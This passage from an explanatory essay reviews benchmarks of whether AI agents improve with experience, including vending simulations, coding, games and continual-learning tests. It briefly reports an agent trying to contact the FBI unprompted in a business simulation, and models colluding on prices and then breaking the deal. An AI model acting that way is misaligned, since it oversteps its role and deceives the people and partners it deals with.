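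Some companies are betting that this remainder is large. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* features the founders of Engram, who want to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights so that it knows the company the way an employee of several years does. In *why we need continual learning*, a16z, another venture capital firm, accepts that memory outside the weights works today but asks whether it can improve much further. Investors in learning systems have a financial interest in the answer. The example of the bookkeeping agent gives them little support, because nearly everything the agent needs to know about Harlow fits in three sentences, and its main difficulty is writing down the third. The video editor's work supports them more, because her feel for an audience came from several hundred cuts. An agent that can't acquire that feel by reading those cuts won't acquire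 it from its own notes about them.

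## Do agents improve over long runs and repeated attempts?

An agent that learned on the job would do better late in a long run than early in it, and better on its fifth try at a kind of task than on its first. Researchers can measure both without settling what counts as learning. But they have to rule out luck, because an agent that learns nothing may still succeed if it tries often enough.

### Trying again

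Suppose an agent has a 20 percent chance of picking a clip that Patel would post, and every attempt starts from scratch. With p for the chance of success on one attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.2 and k = 5, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. Patel gets a usable clip about two times out of three, but the agent is no better at choosing clips, and its fifth attempt has the same 20 percent chance of success as its first. If the agent learned from each attempt and p rose by ten percentage points each time, the fifth attempt would succeed 60 percent of the time, and the chance of at least one success in five would be 93 percent.

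Retrying helps only when somebody can recognize a good attempt and discard the bad ones without harm. Patel can watch five clips and throw four away, and a programmer can run automatic tests on five versions of a program, but an accounts department can't book a Harlow invoice to five different months and keep the best. Retrying also doesn't help with tasks the agent can't do. If it had a 40 percent chance on half its tasks and no chance on the rest, p would still average 20 percent, but it would succeed at least once in five attempts on only 46 percent of the tasks, and in fifty attempts on no more than half. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that revise their own memory and skills, therefore measures how much agents recover by retrying within a task separately from whether the changes they save help on later tasks.

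The blog post *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026) describes Continual-ARC, a test in which an agent can use less of its budget on later attempts only if it has kept something useful from earlier ones. Small grid puzzles disappear for a while and return with a fresh input, so only the method for solving them is worth keeping. Each wrong submission or demonstration uses one unit of the budget, and failing to solve a puzzle uses all sixteen. Three harnesses running GPT-6 Luna with their ordinary memory features chose for themselves what to keep, and it saved them at most 1.7 points, which is practically nothing. One of them loaded a saved skill on nearly all of the 175 returns, but its skills contained only general advice. When the researchers told the same harnesses to keep one working program per puzzle, they saved between 17 and 62 percent of the budget that learning could have saved.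 These figures come from a blogger's account of somebody else's paper, so they need some caution. If they are right, the agents could use a record of their own experience well but were bad at deciding what to record.

### Long runs in simulated worlds

When an agent does badly late in a long run, it may have lost information it needs, which is a failure of memory. It may still have the information but use it badly, which is a failure of judgement. Or it may have met the same problem before, seen how things turned out, and still do no better, which is a failure of learning. The continual learning objection is strictly about failures of learning, although failures of memory often cause them.

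Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, built a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which the agent spends a simulated year ordering stock, setting prices, negotiating with suppliers, paying daily fees and dealing with disruptions. The record of a run contains many millions of tokens, far more than today's context windows hold. A model's headline score is its average over five runs.

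In the original version, described in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the best models of the time made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went wrong. Some models forgot orders or misread delivery schedules, and some got into loops from which they rarely recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found no clear connection between the breakdowns and when the context window filled up, so most of the trouble looks like bad judgement, made worse by the agents' failure to learn from evidence that their actions weren't working.

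The 2026 models did much better at staying in business. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing machines on a busy San Francisco street for a simulated year. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The models could email each other under pseudonyms, and they began to coordinate prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon undercut the minimum price it had suggested. That was probably a failure of judgement or honesty more than of memory.

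These balances don't show whether an agent got better at running the business. A machine that earned $930 every month would end the year with about as much as one that earned almost nothing at first and $1,900 a month by the end. Profits could also rise without any learning, because an agent with more cash can buy more stock. To measure improvement, researchers would have to give the agent the same money, customers and suppliers in December that it had in January, and see whether it earned more.

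An agent can appear to learn between runs when a developer has improved its harness. In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the video game Pokémon Blue in about 800 hours, then again in about half that time. The technical report *Gemini 2.5* (Comanici and colleagues, 2025) explains that the harness changed during the first run, which was a development run, and that the second run used the finished version. The model had the same weights both times, so the developer's changes to the harness probably account for most of the speedup.

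That report also describes failures within a run. Once the context had grown well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. A false belief could also get into its summary and list of goals, and the agent might then pursue an impossible goal for hours. At some points it searched for an item that exists only in a later remake of the game, much as Karpathy's coding agents kept restoring a component that he had removed. A longer memory would have done little to fix these failures to learn, because the agent already had too much in its context, some of it wrong, and it held on to a false belief despite repeated contrary evidence from the game.

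### Living with one's own code

An agent writing software has to build on its own early decisions, which an agent running a vending business mostly doesn't. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages. At each stage the agent gets a new requirement and has to extend the program it has written so far. One problem is to build a tool that searches source code, at first only in Python, then also in JavaScript and C++. Later stages add a more abstract kind of search pattern and eventually three more languages. An agent that ties everything to Python in the first stage has to rewrite much of its code in the second.

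No model completed any of the 36 problems without an error. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8 percent of the stages. This standard is harsh because tests from earlier stages carry over, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1 percent of the stages when the carried-over tests were excluded, and 66.8 percent on the core tests alone. Across the models, the core pass rate fell from 64.6 percent at the start of a problem to 35.5 percent at the end, though later stages may also be inherently harder.

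Orlanski and colleagues also measured how the programs decayed. Each function f, a named piece of a program, gets a mass:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √lines(f)

where CC, the cyclomatic complexity, is the number of independent paths through the function. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions whose CC is above 10. It rises when a programmer keeps patching new cases into a function that is already complicated. It rose in 77 percent of the agents' runs. In one problem, Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, partly because the model wrote a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven options.

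The researchers also measured erosion in 473 open-source Python projects. It averaged 0.34, compared with 0.68 in the agents' programs. Erosion rose in 53 percent of the human projects, and about a fifth as fast per step as in the agents' programs. But the steps are hard to compare. Each agent step added a whole feature, while the researchers randomly sampled up to 30 saved changes from each human project's history, so a step between samples could span one change or many. The difference in average erosion doesn't depend on step size.

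Orlanski and colleagues deliberately limited the agents' memory. Each stage began with only the working directory and none of the earlier conversation, so an agent lost its earlier reasoning about the program's design. Still, a good engineer who opened a 240-line function would split it up without knowing its history, so the agents' failure to do so was chiefly one of judgement. It was also partly a failure to apply knowledge the models already had. A prompt listing bad habits to avoid cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, although the share of stages where it passed every test also fell, from 14.8 to 9.2 percent. The prompt mostly lowered the starting level of erosion and did not stop it from rising. Only GPT-5.4's code improved from start to finish with that prompt.

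The benchmark is less fair as a test of learning, because the agents never saw the results of the hidden tests or the quality scores. People who maintain a program learn much about design from bug reports and colleagues' complaints. The agents had only the growing difficulty of working with their own code, and the average cost of a stage more than doubled between the first and the last. They might have noticed that, but nobody had asked them to. Another benchmark, *EvoClaw*, reconstructs sequences of development goals from the histories of real software. Orlanski and colleagues report that pass rates there fell from 80 to 38 percent as agents' code built up over 98 milestones.

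### What extra hours are worth

At least in 2024, people generally gained more from extra time on a hard problem than AI agents did. *RE-Bench* (2024), by Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR, compared 61 human experts with several AI agents on the same seven open-ended problems in machine learning engineering. With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the people. With eight hours, the people scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high as the best agents.

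The agents had used much of their extra time on fresh attempts, from which the researchers kept the best. The formula above explains why such retrying has diminishing returns. With p at 0.2, the first five attempts bring the chance of a success to 67 percent, and the next five add only 22 points. A person who works on one attempt for eight hours can learn from a mistake in the second hour and use that lesson in the seventh. But the human results at 32 hours also combined several eight-hour attempts, so learning within an attempt explains the human gains up to eight hours but not necessarily the later ones.

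The agents in that study ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, which are now two years old. METR has since found that agents can complete tasks many times longer than they could then, so the point at which people overtake them on such problems has presumably moved well beyond eight hours. It is less clear that agents now learn more as they work. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tested five agents on research tasks with a fixed time limit, and all five reached good results sooner, on average, when they kept material from earlier tasks. This was mainly because they reached a first working solution earlier, though for some agents that solution was also better. After the researchers adjusted for the earlier start and the quality of the first solution, the kept material gave no agent an advantage, so there was no sign that it made the agents better at improving their solutions.

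### Sessions that nobody resets

Benchmarks usually give an agent a clean start for every task, whereas in an office, files, messages and mistakes pile up. In *No Reset*, a paper now under review, Romain Froger and colleagues tested how this buildup affects agents. Voss (2026) reports in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* that Froger's team built sequential versions of two existing benchmarks, GAIA2 and the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. The conversation, memory, files and effects of earlier actions carried over from one task to the next.

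Agents that did well on isolated tasks became noticeably less reliable as old context and errors built up. Voss gives no figure for the decline, but it counts against the hope that an agent will improve with experience, as a human worker normally does, if nobody wipes its session.

Froger and colleagues' remedy is sequential reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model on one task at a time, which gives it little incentive to leave things in a good state for later tasks. The sequential version trains it on whole series of tasks, so it can learn how an early action limits what it can do later. Agents trained this way were more reliable in continuous sessions, and the improvement carried over to kinds of task they hadn't trained on. That transfer suggests that dealing with the effects of one's own earlier actions is a general skill that developers can train, which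 fits Amodei's suggestion that they might train models specially to learn over long contexts.

But all this training takes place before deployment, and the weights stay frozen afterwards. To answer the objection, an agent would have to do the fortieth task in a session better than a fresh copy would. Doing it equally well shows only that the agent hasn't gotten worse during the session.

Agents had similar trouble in other long runs. Those in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) worked for tens of hours, by default told to do whatever they wanted. After a few hours they became less active and often fell into idling loops, and compaction wasn't enough to prevent this. They worked better when the session was reset every hour, with a warning five minutes beforehand so that the agent could update its memory files, which were all it kept after the reset.

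*LongDS-Bench* (2026) found that agents doing long data analyses took fewer steps per request as the session went on, averaging 4.3 fewer by the late stages. They explored and checked less and relied more on what they had already built, which makes an early error harder to catch. Resetting the environment partway through helped where the agent had been doing badly and hurt where it had been doing well. Chance alone would probably produce some of this pattern, because the researchers grouped the tasks by how well the agent had done without a reset, and unusually bad results tend to be followed by better ones on a second try.

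Keeping the full history can also help. In *RevengeBench* (2026), an agent runs experiments over several rounds to work out a program's hidden rules. GPT-5 closed 71.9 percent of the initial gap between its guess and the program's behavior when it kept the conversation from earlier rounds, and 67.2 percent when the harness cleared it each time. Three other models gained between 1 and 3 points from keeping the history. The agents could pass notes to themselves in both conditions, so these small gains are in addition to any benefit from the notes. Every round concerned the same program, which is probably why the history helped. In Froger and colleagues' sessions, an agent also had to work out which parts of the past were relevant to the current task.

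### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

The strongest evidence that a model can learn from its own actions without changing its weights comes from games it has to play without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) consists of short puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells. The player has a few keys and can sometimes click on a cell, but has to discover what the keys do, what the objects are and what counts as winning. Later levels combine what the player had to learn in earlier ones, so a player who learns nothing in the first level will struggle in the fourth.

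The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each completed level it is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI system took and h is the number taken by a good human player on a first attempt. If a person needed 10 actions and the system needed 100, it scores 1 percent. Later levels count for more. Exploration counts as well as execution, so a system can't do well by pressing everything until something happens. Thinking is free, however, and a model may reason for as long as it likes between moves.

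The foundation reports that people can solve all of the games, but only in the sense that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed it. The foundation considered only games that met this threshold. Successful attempts typically took about eight minutes.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent. The foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* that Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 percent in July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), also from the foundation, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September on the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent on a harness that used OpenAI's own context management. The models tested in March had no tools and only a short prompt, so the comparison over time may not be exact, but no plausible difference in setup explains most of the rise.

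This is hard to reconcile with Sutton's view that language models don't learn from the consequences of what they do. A system that works out an unknown game in about as many moves as a capable person is learning from consequences, at least during the game. The optimists' case, which Patel set out in his June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, depends on how efficiently a model learns within a session. By that measure, the best system is now close to people in games of this kind.

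GPT-6 Astra had the same weights for both September scores, so most of what it lost on the standard harness came from how its record of the game was managed, not from an inability to discover rules. There was a hint of this in March, when Opus 4.6 went from 0.0 percent to 97.1 percent in one game with a harness from Duke University that let it run programs over its own action history. In another game it scored 0.0 percent with or without the harness. Researchers had developed the harness on three of the public games, and the foundation concluded that such gains didn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. In September, though, a provider's context management worked on nearly the whole test.

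Some of the rise may come from practice. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how developers could have models practise on millions of generated puzzles. It also gives evidence that models had learned the format of the foundation's earlier tests, since Gemini 3 used the right color codes although its prompt never mentioned them. The private games are different from the public ones by design, so plain memorization is unlikely, but practice on many invented games could still have taught a model how to approach a new one. That would support the reader's reply to Patel that training in enough environments might itself teach a model to learn.

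The result is much weaker evidence about how an agent would perform over six months in a job. The agent at Harlow's customer would file about 18,000 invoices in that time, and most of its mistakes would bring no response. A game lasts a few minutes, shows the effect of every move, and makes clear when a level is complete. The designers also tried to make the games share as little as possible, so that a program written for one would be of little use in another. A system that forgot each game as soon as it finished would therefore lose no points, and the benchmark can't show whether GPT-6 Astra would play its fiftieth game better after playing the other forty-nine.

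## How can one measure whether an agent learns on the job?

To find out whether playing forty-nine games helped GPT-6 Astra with the fiftieth, researchers would need to know how well it plays the fiftieth without having played the others. Office work requires the same comparison. If the agent at Harlow's customer books 97 percent of its invoices correctly in June, it may have been able to do that on its first day with only its weights and standing instructions.

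Even a rise from 90 percent in January to 97 percent in June could have causes other than the agent's learning. The firm may have dropped its messiest supplier. The manager may have learned to write better standing instructions. Or the harness may now let the agent retry entries that the ledger rejects.

These causes are hard to separate even in a purpose-built test. Each of the 120 tasks in *Continual Learning Exam* has five levels, each an assignment from the same job, and the agent has to pass one level to unlock the next. The levels get harder by design, so a falling pass rate wouldn't prove that an agent had failed to learn. *Continual Learning Exam* tests every agent under two rules. Under the first, the agent gets one submission per level. Under the second, an agent that fails a level is told which part of the marking scheme its work fell short on, and it may submit once more. The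 difference between the two results therefore combines the effect of the feedback with the effect of a second try. A lucky second try can also add more than one level to the score, because it unlocks later levels that would otherwise count as failed.

The agents keep their memory under both rules, so comparing the results can't show how much the memory helps. But the benchmark allows a run to start partway up a ladder, with the earlier files supplied. Researchers could then compare an agent that did the first two levels itself with a fresh copy that only received the files.

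### The same tasks with and without a past

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, build their whole test on a comparison of this kind. An agent works through a sequence of related tasks in a stateful run, keeping whatever its harness retains. The same agent also does every task in a stateless run, starting each one with nothing from the others. For task t, the gain is

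gₜ = rₜ(stateful) − rₜ(stateless)

where r is the score. If a task is unusually hard, it is hard in both runs, so its difficulty largely cancels out. So does whatever the model could already do. What remains, apart from chance, is the effect of having done the earlier tasks.

An agent that already scores well has less room to improve, so Asawa and colleagues also divide the average gain by the room available, which they call headroom:

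normalized gain = (stateful − stateless) / (maximum − stateless)

They borrowed this ratio from education research, where Richard Hake had used it in the 1990s to compare physics courses. Suppose one agent scores 0.40 without its past and 0.55 with it, another scores 0.80 and 0.82, and the maximum is 1. Their normalized gains are

(0.55 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.15 / 0.60 = 25 percent

(0.82 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.02 / 0.20 = 10 percent.

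A firm that needs its invoices booked tomorrow should choose the second agent, which does better work even with its memory wiped. The first agent makes much more use of its experience, which is the ability the continual learning objection is about. The two abilities don't always go together in practice. In *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), which also runs the same tasks independently and in sequence, the model with the best independent average was not the one that gained most from the sequence.

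Small errors can change normalized gain a lot when an agent starts near the maximum score. If the second agent's true stateless score were 0.78, its gain would be 0.04 out of a possible 0.22, or 18 percent. Asawa and colleagues averaged most agents' stateful results over five runs, reshuffling the tasks where the design allowed it, but ran the stateless version only once. In their task-by-task results, the margins of error for score and gain are identical, so the margin for gain leaves out chance variation in the stateless run.

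An agent can also show a large gain because it does badly when its memory is wiped. For example, a harness built around a notepad might confuse the model when the notepad is empty. This is one reason to report the stateful score as well, which Asawa and colleagues compare with a fixed baseline, the stateless score of GPT-5.4.

### Tasks with something to learn

Wiping an agent's memory makes no difference if the earlier tasks gave it nothing useful to learn. Asawa and colleagues therefore set three conditions for a task sequence. The agent must initially score well below the maximum because it lacks knowledge that ordinary training couldn't have given it. The tasks must share hidden structure that helps with later ones. The agent must also be able to discover that structure from feedback on its work, such as error messages or failed tests.

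Most existing benchmarks don't meet these conditions, even when their problems are run in sequence, because their designers chose varied and independent problems. *LifelongAgentBench* (2025), an earlier benchmark, uses related tasks. But Asawa and colleagues point out that it organizes them around named skills that a strong model may already have in standard tools such as the database language SQL.

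Their own database task shows what they wanted instead. An agent has to answer 40 questions about a database of Amazon product reviews, such as how many reviews of electronics came from verified buyers, and may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. Nobody tells it how the data is organized, and the researchers made this hard to guess. They abbreviated column names, such as "price" to "prc". Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for office products and musical instruments. One column holds an out-of-date average rating for some of the products, to mislead an agent that doesn't look closely.

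A correct answer scores 1 minus the share of the query budget used, and a wrong one scores zero. An agent that has learned where the electronics reviews are and what the column for verified buyers is called can answer the example question with one query, for a score of 0.93. A wiped agent might need three queries, two of them to rediscover those facts, and would score 0.80, so the gain is 0.13.

After the twentieth question, the researchers change the database. They add a column of updated electronics prices but leave the old one in place. A query that uses the old column still runs without an error but returns an outdated price, much as the ledger accepts a Harlow entry in the wrong month. They also split some dates into separate year and month columns, and rename a table that the agent should no longer use. An agent that trusts its notes completely will now do worse than one that checks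 them, and may do worse than one with no notes.

Normalized gain understates how well an agent learned when the maximum score is out of reach. In the database task, the maximum score of 1 requires answering every question without any queries, but even an agent that knew the layout perfectly would have to query the database to count the reviews. In the example, that agent would capture two thirds of its headroom, so a normalized gain of 25 percent means that an agent learned more than a quarter of what it could have. For a poker task, the researchers used a more realistic maximum, which they estimated by simulating an expert who knows each opponent's strategy but can't see the cards.

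### Stability and plasticity

Two agents with the same gain may have learned in different ways. One may adapt quickly to a change but forget what it knew before, while the other keeps old knowledge but is slow to correct it. Researchers call the ability to adapt quickly plasticity and the ability to keep earlier knowledge stability.

Asawa and colleagues separate them using the points where a task sequence changes, such as the database migration. At the first task after a change, the agent has had no feedback on the new conditions, so any gain there must come from older knowledge that still applies. They count this as stability:

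stability = f × (stateful − stateless, on first tasks) / (maximum − stateless, on all tasks)

where f is the share of tasks that come first in a phase. Plasticity is the same calculation for all the other tasks, and the two add up to the normalized gain. Stability can be negative if an agent misapplies old knowledge after a change, even if it recovers later in the phase.

The division between stability and plasticity is rather crude. The database task has two phases, and the agent has nothing to remember at the first question, so stability depends entirely on the twenty-first, which opens the second phase. Even a perfect answer there would normally add only about 2.5 percentage points to the gain, because it is one question out of forty. Stability has a much larger weight in a task about predicting patients' survival, which has five phases of four instances each. Measured plasticity may also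 include the benefit of old knowledge that only becomes useful at the third or fourth question of a phase. The poker task tests retention more directly, because two of the opponents return after the agent has played against someone else.

Researchers can also test memory on its own. In each trial in *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026), an agent receives a fact, then either a valid update or a conflicting claim from an unreliable source. It then answers questions about the current value, the earlier one and where the information came from. For Harlow, the valid update might be an email from its accounts office about electronic slips, and the unreliable claim a remark by another firm's driver. A good memory would change after the email but not after the remark. Researchers can identify a fault more precisely from such a trial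 than from a long sequence of work, but an agent could answer every question correctly and still book the next invoice wrongly.

### What causes the gain

A positive gain shows that something from the earlier tasks helped, but not whether it was a specific lesson, a useful file or just a reminder to be careful. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* describes a control that separates specific lessons from general reminders. Every task starts in a fresh session. One group of runs gets cards from related tasks, another gets cards from an unrelated series, and a third gets none. Each card is written after an earlier experiment and records a claim, the evidence for it, how widely it applies and when it might fail. If the unrelated cards help as much as the related ones, the agent has probably benefited from general advice. For the invoice agent, the equivalent would be to replace the notes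 about Harlow with another firm's notes about its own suppliers.

The same researchers measure the first solution an agent submits, the final one, and how quickly it finds good ones. For speed, they use the average over the whole time budget B of the best score reached so far:

U = (1/B) ∫₀ᴮ best(t) dt

Suppose two agents have 30 minutes each and both finish with a score of 0.8. One reaches it after 5 minutes and the other after 20, with no earlier submissions. The first has U = 0.8 × 25/30 = 0.67, and the second has U = 0.8 × 10/30 = 0.27. Their final scores alone would not show this difference. It could matter a lot to a firm that pays by the minute, but an agent that reaches the same answer sooner hasn't gained a new ability. The tests by Asawa and colleagues combine efficiency and ability in places, since the database score depends on both accuracy and the number of queries.

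An agent can also seem to learn on the job when it is using knowledge from training. The experiment with cards gave familiar datasets neutral names, so that a model couldn't recognize one and apply a solution it had met in training. *AstronautBench* (Yu and Tian, 2026) uses the video game *Outer Wilds*. The game world resets every 22 minutes, and the player gets further only by knowing more. After each round, *AstronautBench* asks the agent 164 questions about that world and checks whether the moments the agent cites from its own recorded play support its answers. A correct answer without such support may come from something the model read about the game during training. *AstronautBench* also records how far the agent gets. In its trials, knowledge, evidence and progress didn't rise together, so a test that used only one of them could give the wrong impression.

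The choice and order of tasks can determine whether a test detects learning. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary sequences of tasks with sequences built so that earlier solutions, evidence or procedures would be useful later. The ordinary sequences barely distinguished one memory design from another. So if an agent fails to improve over an arbitrary series of tasks, the series may have contained nothing worth remembering. But a sequence built for reuse may exaggerate the value of memory in an office, where only some work repeats.

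*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) tests the same model with different ways of keeping its experience. One version discards the record of each episode, and another puts the complete record of earlier episodes into the prompt. This shows whether an improvement comes from the memory method or from the model.

Memory also costs money. Snorkel AI, which helped develop *Continual Learning Bench*, runs a leaderboard for it that lists cost next to score and gain. An employer would want to compare the agent with memory to a wiped agent that has the same budget and can spend it on a stronger model or more checking. If the wiped agent does as well, the learning is real but not worth paying for.

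### What the tests leave out

All of these tests are short compared with a job. According to Snorkel AI, the six sequences in its benchmark contain 301 tasks in total. The invoice agent would process that many invoices in a little over two days. The longest sequence is 120 hands of poker. *MetaClaw* (2026) simulates 44 workdays, but with only 934 questions. Simulated days can include changing rules and files, but they pass too quickly to capture some of what happens over months, such as a manager leaving or a note becoming outdated so gradually that no single task reveals it.

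Feedback in these tests is also usually clearer than it would be at work. In the first part of MetaClaw, which covers 30 of its simulated days, every question comes with the result of the previous one. The database agent finds out when its answer is wrong. A manager may say that a report "doesn't feel right", complain in March about something from January, or say nothing because she hasn't noticed the mistake. The survival task of Asawa and colleagues is closer to this, since the agent never learns its score and has to compare the studies with each other. But the task doesn't test whether an agent can interpret vague or contradictory feedback, because it gives no feedback at all.

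The most important omission is a comparison with people. Two or three experts reviewed each of Asawa and colleagues' tasks and judged whether performance would improve over time, but the paper reports no human scores on the task sequences. Without those scores, nobody can tell whether a gain of 25 percent is poor, because a new analyst might capture anywhere from 30 to 90 percent of the headroom in forty questions.

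Researchers can measure the human gain by comparing different people, since they can't wipe one person's memory. One group would answer all forty database questions in order, while others would each start at a later question without having seen the earlier ones. The human gain at question thirty would be the difference in performance between the first group and the people who started there. METR's comparison of maintainers with outside contractors was a very small test of roughly this kind.

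Asawa and colleagues also haven't yet tested any method that updates a model's weights during use. Their design allows such a test, because the gain doesn't depend on where an agent stores what it has learned.

### A trial in an accounts department

The objection concerns agents employed over months, so a direct test would have to take place at work. Suppose several firms each hire a new clerk and start using an agent on the same day. Each firm randomly divides its suppliers between the two, and both work for six months with the usual records and manager. The manager corrects both in her own words, ideally without knowing which of them made the entry.

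Every month, the researchers would copy the ledger and give the agent a set of invoices whose correct treatment the firm had already settled separately. A fresh copy of the agent would get the same invoices, with the same weights, standing instructions and access to the ledger, but without the notes and saved sessions. The difference between their scores is the agent's gain. If the fresh copy does as well, the ledger contains everything the agent needed, and six months of experience added nothing. A third copy, with another firm's notes, would show whether the notes help because of the information they contain about this firm. The clerk and a qualified temporary worker on their first day at the firm would take part of the same test, and the difference between their scores would give a human gain to compare with the agent's.

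Some of the test invoices should come from suppliers new to both the agent and the clerk. These would show whether experience with forty suppliers helps with a new one, or whether the agent has only collected facts about those forty.

Bookkeeping errors are rare, so the test would have to be fairly large. If the fresh copy gets 3 percent of invoices wrong and the experienced agent 2 percent, researchers would need about 3,800 invoices for each to detect the difference reliably, according to the usual formula for comparing two proportions. They would need fewer if both processed the same invoices, and more if many of the invoices came from one supplier. Software can process thousands of test invoices in a day, but a clerk can't, so the researchers would have to combine results from clerks at many firms.

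Accuracy alone wouldn't show whether the agent could work as an autonomous employee. The researchers would also have to record how many minutes a week the manager spends checking and correcting each worker, then reduce the checking in stages and measure the cost of the mistakes that get through. It would be strong evidence for the objection if the clerks improved, the agents with memory did no better than their fresh copies, and the firms still had to supervise the agents closely at the end. If the agents' gain matched the clerks', it would count against the third premise, that prompts, context and notes can't carry what a worker learns. If a firm could safely leave even the fresh copy unsupervised, the fifth premise, that autonomous work requires improvement on the job, would be false for that job.

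AI companies release new models every few months, which complicates a trial of this length. If a firm upgraded its agent in the third month, the agent's accuracy might jump because of the new model rather than experience. The researchers could keep the original model for the whole trial, but the result would then describe a system that few firms still used. It would be better to test each new model twice when it is released, once with the previous model's notes and once without them. This would also show whether what one model learned on the job helps the next.

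## What have the tests of on-the-job learning found?

In most comparisons that researchers ran in 2026, agents did better when they could use information from earlier tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best result in *Continual Learning Bench*, without a memory system. The harness kept the full record of earlier tasks in the context window, and the model gained 25.4 percent of its headroom, the room for improvement above its score when its memory was wiped. All twelve combinations of model and harness that Asawa and colleagues tested had a positive average gain.

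However, an average over six unrelated tasks hides large differences between them, so the table shows the gain on each task for seven of the twelve systems. The percentages for single tasks are calculated from the total scores that Asawa and colleagues report. "Plain context" means that the harness keeps everything and summarizes only if the window overflows.

| System | Radio | Code | Survival | Database | Poker | Sales | Average gain | Cost of a full run |
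|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context, Sonnet 4.6 | 24 | 23 | 7 | 25 | 3 | 71 | 25.4 | $30 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 35 | 6 | −13 | 44 | 7 | 65 | 23.9 | $39 |
| Notepad, Sonnet 4.6 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 11 | −25 | 75 | 18.2 | $32 |
| Plain context, Opus 4.7 | 20 | 15 | −3 | 28 | −4 | 61 | 19.5 | $50 |
| Plain context, GPT-5.4 | 38 | 7 | −2 | 24 | −4 | 57 | 20.1 | $18 |
| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 20 | 27 | −3 | 36 | −2 | 42 | 20.2 | $18 |
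| ACE, GPT-5.4 | 0 | 18 | 13 | 7 | 0 | 13 | 8.6 | $63 |

Nearly half of the winner's average comes from the sales task. On the other five tasks alone, it would have gained about 16 percent.

### Gains from keeping data

In the sales task, an agent forecasts demand for a furniture retailer with stores in San Francisco, New York and Chicago. Each year it receives the past year's sales from one store and must predict five years of sales for 75 combinations of product, store and year, including stores whose sales it didn't receive that year. The score is 1 minus the ratio of total error to total sales. The retailer's system discards old data, but the agent's working folder survives from year to year. An agent that keeps its folder can therefore fit its forecast to several years of sales from all three stores, while an agent whose folder is wiped has only one year from one store. Sonnet 4.6 scored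 0.83 with its folder kept and 0.43 with it wiped.

That is a large and useful improvement, but much of it probably comes from having more data. A retailer that kept its sales records could give them to a fresh copy of the agent, which might then do nearly as well.

The radio task also rewards good record-keeping. An agent receives 90 scans of a band of radio frequencies and reports after each one which parts transmitters occupy. Transmitters can go silent for long stretches, so the agent has to remember the ones it saw earlier. The score is the overlap between the reported and the true occupied spectrum, divided by all the spectrum that either covers. With their memory wiped before each scan, all twelve systems scored 0.22, presumably because they could report only what that scan contained. With plain context, GPT-5.4 reached 0.51. ACE stayed at 0.22, perhaps because its playbook is designed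 to collect lessons about how to do a task, and this task requires a list of channels.

The database task is better evidence of learning, because the agent has to discover the hidden layout. Agents whose memory had been wiped often scored zero on a question. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.55 with its memory and 0.21 without it. But Asawa and colleagues also found that some agents formed a wrong belief about the database early on and kept it after being marked wrong, much as Gemini did in Pokémon.

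### Tasks where experience barely helped

No system captured more than 7 percent of its headroom at poker, although the opponents followed fixed rules. One opponent calls every bet and never bluffs. A person who noticed this would stop bluffing and bet heavily on good hands. The agents had 20 hands to notice it before the opponent changed.

One agent seems to have played much worse because of its notes. Sonnet 4.6 won 115 big blinds (the standard unit of stakes) over the 120 hands when it kept its notepad, and 317 when the notepad was wiped before every hand. The higher score was probably not luck, because the same model won 317 and 285 in two other harnesses when its memory was wiped. The opponent changes four times, so the agent may have noted a rule that worked against one opponent and wrongly applied it to the next.

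The survival task produced even less learning. The agent reads a series of studies of an invented disease and estimates survival for 36 groups of patients. Each study measures only some of the relevant traits and uses its own names for them, so the agent has to carry over what it learned from earlier studies. The experts who reviewed the task judged this possible. In one run, the agent reached the fifteenth study with relevant observations from earlier ones in its notes, but it decided that 28 of the 36 groups belonged to "a different study schema" and gave them all the same three survival rates. It scored almost exactly what it would have by applying the study's overall average to everyone. The agent had kept the information but failed to see that it applied.

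In the code task, agents fix 19 bugs in two open-source Python projects and score higher if they use fewer steps. Four of the twelve systems did worse with their past experience than without it. Familiarity helped less than METR's comparison of maintainers with contractors might suggest, but nine or ten bugs per project gave the agents little experience to learn from. Both projects are also public, so the models may have known them from training and had less to learn on the job.

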